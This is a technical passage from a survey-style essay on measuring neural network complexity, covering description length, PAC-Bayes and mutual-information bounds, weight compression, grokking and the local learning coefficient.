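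*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports weight norms for models trained with the Muon optimiser. With a scaled form of weight decay, the norm stayed near 0.20 at a width of 512 and 0.17 at 768. With constant decay, it ended near 0.05 and 0.04. Both pairs fall slightly with width, as expected if decay has erased the starting weights. However, two widths are too few to establish a trend, and norms this small are probably averages or otherwise rescaled, in which case the total norm could still have grown. The comparison at a fixed width is clearer. At 512, the models with scaled decay matched the constant-decay run's best loss in fewer steps, with a norm about four times as large.

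## Counting the information stored in the weights

A weight norm adds up the sizes of the weights and ignores how precise each one has to be. One digit is enough to state a weight if moving it from 0.3 to 0.4 hardly changes the network's predictions, but it takes four if moving it from 0.3141 to 0.3142 changes them. Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) accounts for this difference by measuring complexity as the number of bits needed to send a trained network to someone else.

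### Sending a network as a message

A sender and a receiver both have the training inputs and have agreed on an architecture, but only the sender has the right answers. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights, then the correction to its output on each training example, so that the receiver can rebuild every answer. A more complex network needs smaller corrections but takes more bits to send. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network minimizes the total number of bits for the weights and corrections.

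An efficient code needs −ln p nats to send a value that has probability p, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose the sender rounds every number to the same fine grid, and treats the corrections and the weights as draws from Gaussian distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations σₑ and σ_w. The part of the message that training can shorten is then

Σ (corrections)²/(2σₑ²) + ‖w‖²/(2σ_w²)

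Multiplying by 2σₑ² turns this into the squared loss plus an L2 penalty with λ = σₑ²/σ_w², so weight decay shortens a message of this kind. But the sender states every weight to the same number of decimal places, which Hinton and van Camp called "a terrible waste of bits".

Their improvement was to make the weights noisy. Training chooses an average value for each weight and the amount of Gaussian noise around it, and the network has to perform well with the noise switched on. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior, the distribution they expect the weights to come from. For K weights with average values w and noise variance s₁², and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s₀², the message takes

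‖w‖²/(2s₀²) + (K/2) · (s₁²/s₀² − 1 − ln(s₁²/s₀²)) nats

The part with ‖w‖² is an L2 penalty with λ = 1/s₀². The rest is the cost of precision, which L2 leaves out. Here are the two costs for K = 1,000, a squared norm of 10 and s₀ = 0.1:

| Noise the weights tolerate, s₁ | Norm term | Precision term | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 1,810 | 2,310 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 320 | 820 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

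An L2 penalty assigns the same complexity to these three networks, although the most sensitive one needs a message more than four times as long as the least sensitive one does.

Messages can be this short, even though the sender transmits an exact value for every weight, because the receiver can recover some of the bits used to choose those values. With s₁ = 0.05 and a grid spacing of 0.0001, an average weight in this network takes 8.45 nats to send. The sender used random bits to pick its exact value from the noise distribution. Once the receiver has rebuilt the right answers, they can rerun the training, work out the same noise distribution and recover those random bits. The recovered bits amount to 7.63 nats per weight, so the net length is 0.82 nats per weight. A finer grid raises the sent and recovered amounts equally. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola,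 2004) traces this "bits-back" argument to Wallace in 1990.

If the receiver knows the random weights that training started from, the prior can be centred on those instead of zero, and ‖w‖² becomes the squared distance from initialisation. In the illustrative network of 4,096 units, where the norm is 91 and the distance from initialisation is 10, this makes the norm term about 83 times smaller. The L2 penalty and the squared distance from initialisation therefore come from the same code length formula with different priors, and both omit the precision term.

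Hinton and van Camp tested their method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each, using 105 training examples and a network with 521 weights. On 420 new molecules, the squared error relative to always guessing the average was 0.967 with no penalty, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay and 0.286 with the information penalty. The improvement over weight decay is small and comes from one dataset. They reported that the network with the shortest total message had equal weights everywhere except for the output constant, and predicted about as badly as guessing the average. To avoid this solution, they had to start with a twentieth of the information penalty and raise it gradually.

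### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds connect a short message to small errors on new data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) McAllester published an early version in 1999. In a common later form, for errors between 0 and 1 and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error on new data ≤ average training error + √((KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m)

Here KL is the code length above, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of trained weights and the prior. Both averages are over the noise in the weights.

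With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees the 1,000-weight network a gap of at most 15 percentage points if its message takes 2,310 nats, and 9 points if it takes 820. Adding noise to the weights shortens the message, but too much noise raises the training error, so the best guarantee comes from a noise level that balances the two. The prior must not depend on the training data, but the bound doesn't restrict the training procedure, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out.

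That paper uses a prior under which a network's probability falls with the length of its description, so its bound is nearly the same as the Kolmogorov-complexity bound that Wilson uses. It applies the bound to the changes that further training makes to a large language model's weights. This is another way of centring the prior on the starting point, since the receiver already has the original model.

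The prior that gives the shortest average message is the distribution of trained weights over all the training sets one might have drawn. With that prior, the average message length equals the mutual information between the weights and the training set, I(w; D), which is what information in the weights means. It is zero if training always produces the same weights. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) accordingly describes mutual-information bounds as PAC-Bayes bounds with the best possible prior. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) gives the standard one:

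average generalisation gap ≤ √(2R² · I(w; D) / m)

R measures how much a fixed network's loss varies between examples, and is at most ½ when the loss lies between 0 and 1. Like the Kolmogorov-complexity bound, this bound gives no guarantee for a network that memorises random ten-class labels, because storing at least ln 10 = 2.30 nats per example makes the right-hand side exceed 1.

### Achille and Soatto's account of overfitting

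Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, used this quantity to explain when networks overfit. They split the average training loss, measured by cross-entropy, into four parts:

training loss = intrinsic error + missing information + inefficiency − memorised information

The intrinsic error is the error that would remain even if one knew the true process that generated the labels. The missing information is the information in the training set about that process that the weights fail to capture. The inefficiency is the extra loss that arises when the network predicts less well than the information in its weights allows. The memorised information is what the weights contain about the particular training labels beyond what one could learn from the true process.

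Only the memorised information lowers the loss. For random ten-class labels, the intrinsic error is 2.30 nats per label and there is nothing to learn, so the only way to bring the loss to zero is to memorise 2.30 nats per label. Achille and Soatto would have liked to add the memorised part back to the loss, but computing it is at least as hard as fitting the model. They penalised all the information in the weights instead:

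cross-entropy + β · I(w; D)

This penalty also discourages useful information, but less strongly as the training set grows. The information needed to describe the true process has a fixed upper limit, while the information needed to memorise labels grows in proportion to the number of examples.

With random labels, memorising one label lowers the cross-entropy by 2.30 nats and adds at least 2.30 nats to the information. The split therefore predicts that memorising can lower the total loss only if β is below 1, regardless of the network's size or architecture.

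### Learning how much noise each weight can tolerate

Nobody can compute I(w; D) for a real network, because that requires knowing the distribution of weights over all possible training sets. Achille and Soatto replaced that distribution with a fixed prior, which can only make the code longer, so the result is an upper bound on I(w; D).

They multiplied each weight by random noise with mean 1 and a learned strength αᵢ. This builds on variational dropout, which Kingma and colleagues introduced in 2015. Unlike ordinary dropout, variational dropout learns the noise strength during training, which is practical because the method gives usable gradients for both the noise and the weights. With β = 1, the penalised loss is the standard objective of variational Bayesian inference. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* presents a method for training on the same kind of objective. The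 method is easy to implement, suits most architectures and helps prune unneeded weights.

For the prior, Achille and Soatto used a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to every order of magnitude. Under this prior the information is at most

−½ Σ ln αᵢ + C

where C is a constant. A weight that tolerates about 10% noise has αᵢ = 0.01 and contributes 2.30 nats, and one that tolerates about 1% contributes 4.61. The size of the weight doesn't appear at all. Rescaling a hidden unit changes its weights but not the percentage of noise they tolerate, so this measure passes the rescaling test, which the raw weight norm and the Gaussian code length both fail.

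They also showed that the noise a weight tolerates at a minimum of the loss is inversely proportional to the product of wᵢ² and the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction. If a rescaling multiplies a weight by 10, it divides the curvature by 100, so the product stays the same. The information therefore depends on the squared weight only through its product with the curvature.

### Random labels, and a U-shaped curve

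Achille and Soatto trained a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, using training sets of various sizes and no weight decay. The network memorised all the labels when β was small, but abruptly stopped memorising them near β = 1. An all-convolutional network and a ResNet, trained on 10,000 random labels, stopped memorising at similar values of β, slightly below 1.

They then fixed β at 0.1 and trained on 30,000 images with an increasing share of random labels. The information rose steadily, and fitting entirely random labels took about 3 nats more per example. The minimum is 2.30 nats, so their upper limit on the information is perhaps a third too high. The overestimate may also explain why memorisation stopped a little early, since at 3 nats per label the break-even value of β is 2.30/3, or about 0.77.

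This is good evidence that the measure passes the random-label test. The theory predicted the transition before the experiment, and the constant C cancels because the compared networks have the same architecture. With true labels, the same network could fit the data with little overfitting over a wide range of β above 1, and the information needed to do so levelled off as the training set grew.

Two further experiments used the all-convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with true labels. Varying β produced a U-shaped curve of test error, with too little information in the weights at one end and too much at the other. The U shape alone is weak support for information as a measure of complexity, because varying the strength of almost any regulariser can produce one, as varying weight decay did on Tiny-ImageNet.

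In the other experiment, Achille and Soatto widened a convolutional network by multiplying the number of filters in every layer. Test error fell, then levelled off and did not rise again. They used ordinary weight decay in these runs, with no information penalty, and did not report the information in the weights. They had varied information at only one width, so the two plots together make it plausible, but don't show, that wider networks store no more information than narrow ones.

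### Comparing networks of different widths

The log-uniform prior would have made a direct comparison difficult because its total probability is infinite, which makes the constant C arbitrary. This doesn't matter when comparing noise levels within one network, but each weight contributes a term to C, so C grows with width.

Suppose a narrow network has 1,000 weights with α = 0.01, and a wide one has 4,000 weights with α = 0.5. With C = 0, the narrow network stores about 2,300 nats and the wide one about 1,390. Restricting the prior to weights between, say, 0.000001 and 1 makes it proper and adds about 1.2 nats per weight. The totals become about 3,500 and 6,200, so the wide network now stores more. A different range would change the totals again.

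Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the arbitrary constant makes their bound on test error vacuous. They point to two remedies. Neklyudov and colleagues use a proper log-uniform prior. Dziugaite and Roy use Gaussian distributions for both the prior and the noise, and obtain a non-vacuous guarantee for real networks.

With Gaussians, the formula gives some idea of how information might change with width. Let r be the distance of the weights from the centre of the prior. With the best choice of s₀, the code length becomes

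(K/2) · ln(1 + r²/(K s₁²))

For r² = 10 and s₁ = 0.05, this is about 805 nats with 1,000 weights and 1,680 with 10,000, and it can't exceed 2,000 for any number of weights. Extra weights add little to the code length if they don't need to be precise. The hidden layer's distance from initialisation fell with width in the CIFAR-10 measurements, so the layer's code length could fall too.

The output layer is less favourable. Each output sums h hidden units, so independent noise on the outgoing weights adds up too. To keep the outputs equally accurate, the tolerated variance s₁² has to shrink in proportion to 1/h. If r stays about the same for that layer, the code length then grows in proportion to h. The Gaussian code length may therefore fail the width test even when the function doesn't get more complex. We can only find out how the two effects balance by measuring them.

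### Dependence on the prior

The total depends on the prior even when the network and its noise stay the same. For the 1,000-weight network with s₁ = 0.05, the total is 820 nats when the prior has s₀ = 0.1, about 2,500 when s₀ = 1, and about 14,200 when s₀ = 0.02.

Hinton and van Camp let the training data choose the mean and variance of their prior and did not count the bits needed to send those two numbers. This is harmless for a description length because two numbers add little to it. A PAC-Bayes bound requires more care, but one can list candidate priors before training and add a small term to the bound for choosing among them. Finding a prior that matches the pattern of weights in a real network is harder. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many standard applications of PAC-Bayes to network weights give vacuous results, and links this to the number of parameters and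 uninformative priors. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) reports that even the best of these bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

The rescaling problem is harder to remove. According to Achille and Soatto, the log-uniform distribution is the only prior unaffected by changes of scale, but it defines the amount of information only up to an arbitrary constant. A prior on individual weights therefore cannot both pass the rescaling test and give definite totals. This is a serious limitation when measuring a function's true complexity. It matters less for a guarantee, since a PAC-Bayes bound is valid with any prior fixed in advance, and a bad choice only makes the bound loose.

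### Infinite information in deterministic training

If training is deterministic and the data are real numbers, the information in the weights can be infinite. For example, a model might have one weight, equal to the average of the training measurements. Such a model can overfit only a little, but almost every training set gives the weight a different value with infinitely many digits. The Gaussian formula has the same problem, because its precision term grows without limit as s₁ goes to zero.

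The randomness in stochastic gradient descent may come only from the starting weights and the order of the examples, so researchers have often analysed a copy of the trained network with Gaussian noise added to its weights. The noise makes the information finite, but the analysis then needs an extra term for how much the loss differs between the copy and the original.

Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed a different repair, conditional mutual information. One draws 2m examples, arranges them in m pairs, and flips a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The measure is how much the weights reveal about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. It can't exceed m ln 2 nats, because there are only m coins. For a loss between 0 and 1,

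average generalisation gap ≤ √(2 · CMI / m)

The measure is always finite, but the bound isn't always useful. If the weights reveal every coin flip, the right-hand side is 1.18.

### Easy problems that need a lot of information

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) shows that some easy learning problems require the weights to store a lot of information. Each example z is a list of d numbers, each equal to +1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is ‖w − z‖². The best w is the average of z over the whole population, so the learner has to estimate d averages. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on d. But Livni proved that for any learner that reaches that accuracy, there is some distribution of examples for which the information in the weights grows in proportion to d.

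Suppose there are m = 1,000 examples with d = 1,000,000 coordinates, and every sign is a fair coin flip. The learner outputs the average of its examples plus noise that doubles the estimation error. The true generalisation gap is 2/m = 0.002. Each coordinate of the output carries about 0.35 nats of information about the training set, so all the coordinates together carry about 350,000. With R = 1, in line with the version of the bound that Livni analyses, the guarantee is a gap of at most 26, while typical losses are about 1. Adding enough noise to lower the guarantee to 0.1 would raise the loss by about 100.

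A limit on the weight norm does explain this case. Livni's learner must keep ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and a standard argument for linear models shows that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m for every d. This is a point in favour of norms, since the information bound fails here.

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, found a failure specific to gradient descent. Their examples are lists of zeros and ones from fair coin flips, long enough that some positions are 0 in every training example by chance. With 20 examples, the lists have about 630 million positions, of which about 600 are 0 in all 20. The loss is designed so that gradient descent gives the weights at those positions a distinctive value. Anyone who sees the weights can then find the positions and conclude that any candidate example with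 a 1 in one of them was not in the training set.

The weights therefore reveal almost the whole training set, even though gradient descent's generalisation gap on this problem shrinks like 1/√m. Haghifam and colleagues proved that the mutual-information and conditional bounds don't shrink, and that PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same construction. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights doesn't fix any of these bounds, because noise strong enough to hide the positions adds up over an enormous number of weights and makes the loss too high.

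Livni had left open whether any accurate learner could keep its conditional mutual information low in problems like his. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) showed that none can. In the general case, a learner within ε of the best possible loss must reveal on the order of 1/ε² nats on some distribution. Since about 1/ε² examples are enough to reach that accuracy, the learner reveals a fixed share of its training set. The paper also describes an attack that identifies a large fraction of the training examples from the weights. Accurate learners in these problems must therefore memorise in this sense, but they still generalise.

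### Replies and repairs

These results concern worst cases in convex problems, which are simpler than neural networks but can have far more dimensions per example. The recipe of Haghifam and colleagues has about 30 million weights per training example, compared with 24 in the 512-unit network of the random-label experiment. The results therefore don't show that networks trained on photographs store this much information. Haghifam and colleagues note that information-based bounds have given non-vacuous guarantees for deep networks trained with added noise.

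Another, simpler way to tighten the bound in the coin-flip example is to use a smaller R. R = 1 was based on the typical size of the loss, but R only has to cover how much the loss of a fixed w varies between examples, which here is at most about 2/√d, or 0.002. With this R, the same 350,000 nats guarantee a gap of at most about 0.05. The information is large because there are so many coordinates, but each has very little effect on the loss.

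Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) give a general fix based on a related idea in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*. They project the weights onto a small number of random directions, add noise, and measure the conditional mutual information of the result. Their bound adds a term for how much the projection and noise change the generalisation gap. One random direction is enough for the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, because the gap depends only on an inner product between the weights and the data, and random projections preserve inner products on average.

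Suppose the loss changes by at most L times the distance the weights move, and the weights stay within a radius R₀. The newer bound on these problems is then 8LR₀/√m, where m is the number of examples. With L = R₀ = 1 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.08, while the older bound stays constant as m grows. For the gradient-descent problem, an earlier bound based on lossy compression shrinks like 1/m.

They also showed that, in this class of problems, every learner that memorises has a compressed version with nearly the same generalisation gap, and no attack can trace that version back to the training data. This doesn't contradict Attias and colleagues, because their theorem applies only to learners with bounded weights and the compressed version's weights are not bounded. The compressed version need not predict well, since only its generalisation gap has to be similar to the original's. This approach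 recovers the guarantee by measuring the information in the compressed version, and the original weights still contain just as much information about the training set.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes all these theories as versions of the claim that limited memorisation of the training data is a key factor in generalisation. It argues that if a network keeps its training performance after compression, that is strong evidence that its weights contain little information. Direct estimates of that information are often poor.

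Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to bound the description length of the trained weights without estimating it directly. They train a network on the first block of data and use it to predict the labels in the next block, then train on both blocks to predict the third, and so on. They add up the nats needed to encode all the labels using these predictions, then subtract the nats needed to encode the same labels using the final network. If the block-by-block predictions take 0.5 nats per label on average and the final network's take 0.01, the difference over 50,000 labels is 24,500 nats. They proved that, for networks that almost fit their training data, the average difference is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights.

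The difference can be computed from training runs without a prior on the weights or held-out data. Its correlation with the generalisation error was above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But it depends on the whole course of learning, so a training method that learns slowly from small amounts of data gets a higher value than a faster one, even if both end with the same function.

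## Measuring how far a trained network can be compressed

Yang and colleagues bound the description length of trained weights by adding up prediction losses, without examining the weights. Compressing the file that stores the weights is more direct, and a smaller file gives a tighter upper bound on the network's Kolmogorov complexity.

### Why zipping the weights tells us little

A computer usually stores a weight in 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude and 23 for the digits. Most of those digits are noise left over from the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. General-purpose compressors such as gzip and bzip2 save space where a file repeats itself, which random digits don't do, so the compressed file still consists mostly of noise.

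Compressed file size can greatly overestimate a network's true complexity, and an untrained network is the extreme case. A very short program can regenerate its weights from the random seed, but bzip2 cannot recover the seed from the weights, so the file hardly shrinks.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, zipped the raw weights of small transformers at many points during training. The file size stayed almost flat, even as some networks went from random guessing to memorising to generalising. The only sign of change was a slight dip around step 1,000, when the regularised networks began to generalise.

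Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, tried to locate the noise in the weights of five ImageNet classifiers. They rounded the weights to 16 bits and separated the bits into 16 planes, with every weight's most significant bit in the first plane, the next bit in the second, and so on. They cut each plane into 4 × 4 blocks and looked up each block's complexity in a table. The table was built by simulating a very large number of tiny computer programs, and a block counts as simple if many of the programs print it.

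Only the top five planes had clearly more structure than random bits, and the lowest planes looked random. Similarly, accuracy held up fairly well when the weights were rounded to about 4 to 6 bits each. In other experiments, gzip didn't track learning when applied to the raw weights, but it did better when applied to the planes separately. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from isolating the noise before compressing, whatever the compressor.

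### Compressing up to a tolerated loss

No general procedure can decide whether a string of digits is random. DeMoss and colleagues let the loss decide instead. They treat a detail of the weights as noise if removing it leaves the training loss nearly unchanged, much as JPEG discards detail that the eye doesn't notice. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split each weight matrix into its separate directions, ranked by singular value, and keep the largest until they make up a share τ of the total.
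2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
3. Run the simplified network on the training data, and reject it if its loss differs from the original's by ε or more.
4. Compress the numbers with bzip2 and record the file size.
5. Try other values of τ and Δ, using the earlier results to choose the next ones, and report the smallest file.

A 512 × 128 weight matrix has 65,536 numbers. Storing k of its directions takes 640 × k numbers, so this saves space only if k is 102 or less. Ten directions take 6,400 numbers, about a tenth of the original. Rounding then creates repeated values, which bzip2 can compress. With Δ = 0.05, for example, both 0.3141 and 0.2873 become 0.30.

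DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than naive methods. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large as rounding combined with the low-rank step. It also did not show the rise and fall in size, described below, for networks trained with weight decay on two of the four tasks.

The file describes the simplified network, which computes a slightly different function from the original, and ε sets how different it may be. Most of the paper's plots use ε = 1. If the loss is the usual average per example, this is a loose tolerance, because random guessing on the paper's tasks gives a loss of only 4.73 nats. But the main pattern was the same at other tolerances.

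The measure fails the rescaling test. If rescaling multiplies one layer's weights by 10 and divides the next layer's by 10, the second layer needs a step size ten times finer. Because one Δ applies to the whole network, the first layer gets the finer step too. Its weights are also ten times larger, so they spread over 100 times as many steps and can take up to 6.6 extra bits each. DeMoss and colleagues note that a separate Δ for each layer would compress better. Separate Δs would also remove this problem when whole layers are rescaled, but not when single units are.

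### Grokking

DeMoss and colleagues tested the measure on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022, using small arithmetic problems. In DeMoss and colleagues' version, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must compute an operation modulo 113. For addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37.

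There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions per operation. The network trains on 20% of them for addition and multiplication, and on 30% for subtraction and division. It soon gets every training question right but does badly on the rest. Many steps later, with training accuracy still at 100%, accuracy on the unseen questions rises to 100%.

Grokking is a good test for a complexity measure because the same network fits the same training data in two ways, first by memorising the answers and later by finding the rule, and the training loss is low both times. Memorising 2,554 answers takes about 17,400 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer, while the rule for addition fits in one line of code. A measure of the function's complexity should therefore be higher while the network memorises than after it finds the rule.

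DeMoss and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition and multiplication, and two-layer transformers on subtraction and division. They compared training with no regulariser, with weight decay alone, and with their own regulariser. With their regulariser, the compressed size rose as the network memorised, peaked, and fell as it generalised. Without any regulariser, the compressed size rose and stayed high, and the network never generalised.

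Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found something similar on addition modulo 97, using a plain network with two hidden layers. The network fitted the training data within a few passes and generalised after about 1,000 passes. Their estimate of its complexity stayed high until the error on new data had fallen, and declined from then on. On photographs of clothing, the estimate rose when a network began to overfit. Both groups' measures therefore distinguish memorising from generalising within a single network.

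The compressed networks are still far too large for the Kolmogorov-complexity bound to rule out any error rate, so all the bounds are vacuous. With 2,554 training examples, the bound is informative only if the network's description is shorter than about 7,000 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. DeMoss and colleagues find the vacuous bounds unsurprising for large models and a small dataset.

A one-layer transformer of this size has roughly 230,000 weights, which take up 0.9 megabytes. Compressed to a thirty-fifth of that size, it would still take up about 26 kilobytes, or 200,000 bits, more than ten times the length of the list of training answers. Compressed size can show when a network becomes simpler, but it is probably a poor estimate of how simple the network is.

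### Range and precision

Like Hinton and van Camp, DeMoss and colleagues object that weight decay puts a cost on the range of the weights but none on their precision. The number of bits that a single weight can hold is roughly

log₂(range / precision)

A weight that ranges up to 1 can hold about 10 bits if the network relies on steps as small as 0.001. If weight decay shrinks the range to 0.1, the capacity falls to 6.6 bits. But if the network then starts to rely on steps of 0.0001, the capacity returns to about 10 bits.

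Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, make the same objection using fractions. A weight of 0.1 is 1/10, which takes few bits to write down. A weight of 0.02234 is smaller, so L2 penalizes it less, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes many more bits. In principle, a network could store an entire text in the digits of one small weight.

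The regulariser of DeMoss and colleagues therefore adds two parts to weight decay. One is Gaussian noise on the weights at every training step, as in Hinton and van Camp's method, which stops the network from relying on detail finer than the noise. The other is a penalty on spectral entropy. To compute it, divide a matrix's singular values by their sum so that they add up to 1, and call the results s₁, s₂ and so on. The spectral entropy is

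H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

and e^H acts as an effective rank. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.18, because nearly all of the matrix's effect is in one direction.

The L2 penalty on a single matrix is the sum of its squared singular values. It is 4 for a matrix with one nonzero singular value of 2 and also for a matrix with four nonzero singular values of 1, but the spectral entropy is 0 for the first and 1.39 for the second. Scaling up the whole matrix increases the L2 penalty but leaves the spectral entropy unchanged.

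Networks trained with the full regulariser had a lower effective rank and compressed further than those trained with weight decay alone, and their bounds were the lowest on every task. This comparison favours the new regulariser because the measure rewards low rank and coarse precision, which the entropy penalty and the noise encourage. Similarly, L2 was certain to look good when Sharma and colleagues measured complexity by the weight norm. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the entropy penalty.

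The experiments support the claim that weight decay leaves removable detail in the weights. They don't show that this detail hurt performance on new data, since weight decay alone was enough to make the networks generalise on all four operations.

### The local learning coefficient

The size of a compressed file depends on the compressor and the rounding scheme. The local learning coefficient avoids this dependence by measuring how precisely the weights need to be set. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models like neural networks, where many different weight settings compute the same function.

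Start from trained weights at a minimum of the loss and choose a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks roughly like

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^κ

and the exponent κ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula has an extra factor that changes much more slowly.) Here are three losses that depend on two weights:

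| Loss near the minimum | Near-optimal region | κ | Shrinkage when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc with radius √ε | 1 | 100-fold |
| w₁² | a strip of width 2√ε | ½ | 10-fold |
| w₁⁴ | a strip of width 2ε^¼ | ¼ | 3.2-fold |

In the first row, both weights matter, and κ is half the number of weights, as in any classical statistical model. In the second row, w₂ can take any value, so the sender of a message would not have to state it. In the third, w₁ matters but tolerates larger errors. A lower κ means the weights need less precision.

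Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this to description length. Picking out a small region of weight space takes more bits than picking out a large one. With n training examples, it isn't worth stating the weights so precisely that the average loss improves by much less than 1/n. They prove that some code for the model and the data together is longer than the ideal code for the data by about

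κ ln n nats

A classical model with 1,000 weights has κ = 500, so with 50,000 examples its complexity penalty is about 5,400 nats. For a neural network with the same number of weights and κ = 50, the penalty would be about 540 nats. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true process exactly and that the examples are independent.

The coefficient passes the rescaling test. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) show in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that it keeps its value under very general changes in how one writes down the weights. Curvature measures, which describe how steeply the loss rises around the minimum, lack this property.

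Nobody can compute κ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. They run a noisy version of gradient descent from the trained weights, with a term that pulls it back toward them. If the loss rises a lot on average, few nearby settings of the weights have low loss, and the estimate is high. The pull uses ordinary distance between weights, so the estimate can depend on their scale even though κ itself doesn't.

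Cullen and colleagues tracked the estimate through grokking on addition modulo 53, averaging over 100 runs. Their network had 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. As the network generalised, the estimate, calculated only from training data, rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy barely changed. This agrees with the rise and fall in compressed size, although the method involves no compression.

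They also tracked the total curvature of the loss. It rose and fell with the coefficient until the network had generalised, then rose again while the coefficient kept falling. A network can therefore appear to be getting simpler by one measure and more complex by the other.

### The coefficient and compression in language models

If κ measures how precise the weights need to be, networks with a higher κ should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved at many points in training.

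In their main test, they clipped the weights to a range, rounded them to evenly spaced values, and chose the range that kept the loss lowest. They then found the smallest number of values for which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. This number increased almost linearly with the estimated coefficient over a large part of training. A straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in every model they fitted, after they excluded some checkpoints.

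The other compression methods agreed less well:

- **Factorisation.** Replacing weight matrices with low-rank products mostly became harder as the coefficient rose. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model the trend flattened late in training.
- **Noise.** Models with a higher coefficient mostly tolerated less noise when its size was proportional to each weight. With noise of a fixed size the picture was less clear, probably because the weights themselves changed in size during training.
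- **Pruning.** After removing attention heads (the parts of a transformer that choose which earlier words to use) and retraining briefly, the loss curves were too jagged to compare with the coefficient.

Rounding also matched less closely when they set the range by the largest weight instead of tuning it. They left the last checkpoint of the smallest model out of most tests because they suspected its training had become unstable.

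The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both quantities rise through most of training, and almost any two steadily growing quantities would match well. Urdshals and colleagues found that the number of values needed looks much the same plotted against the training step as against the coefficient. A harder test would compare models with the same amount of training but different coefficients.

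The absolute values are also implausible. The theory implies that rounding needs about (κ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where d is the number of weights. The estimates of κ are in the hundreds. For the 70-million-parameter model, κ = 300 and ε = 0.5 give about four millionths of a bit per weight, but the rounding scheme needs at least one bit. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic for large networks and depend on settings that nobody fully understands, so they compare values only within one model during training.

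### Training for a short description

One could also try to minimise description length during training, in place of the weight norm. Abudy and colleagues tried this on small networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequences followed exact rules, such as a run of a's followed by equally many b's, or correctly matched brackets. For each task, they started the search from a network that solves it perfectly, to see whether each training objective would keep that solution.

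The objective is the total message length from the minimum description length principle, with each weight written as a fraction. The table shows the percentage by which the final loss on new data exceeded the theoretical optimum.

| Task | Description length | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Two kinds of matched brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
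| Addition formulas | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Searches using the description-length objective kept the perfect solution or found a shorter one that was nearly as good. On one task with a single kind of bracket, the resulting network took 113 bits to encode, compared with 1,140 for the network found using L2. The L2 search had moved from a perfect solution to one that fitted the training strings more closely.

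A description length in whole bits jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the better ones. It ran for up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores, for networks with at most 1,024 units. When they started gradient descent from the perfect weights, L2 also made the networks worse, and on the single-bracket task it harmed them more than training with no penalty did. But they fixed λ at 1 in those runs, and a tuned value might have done better.

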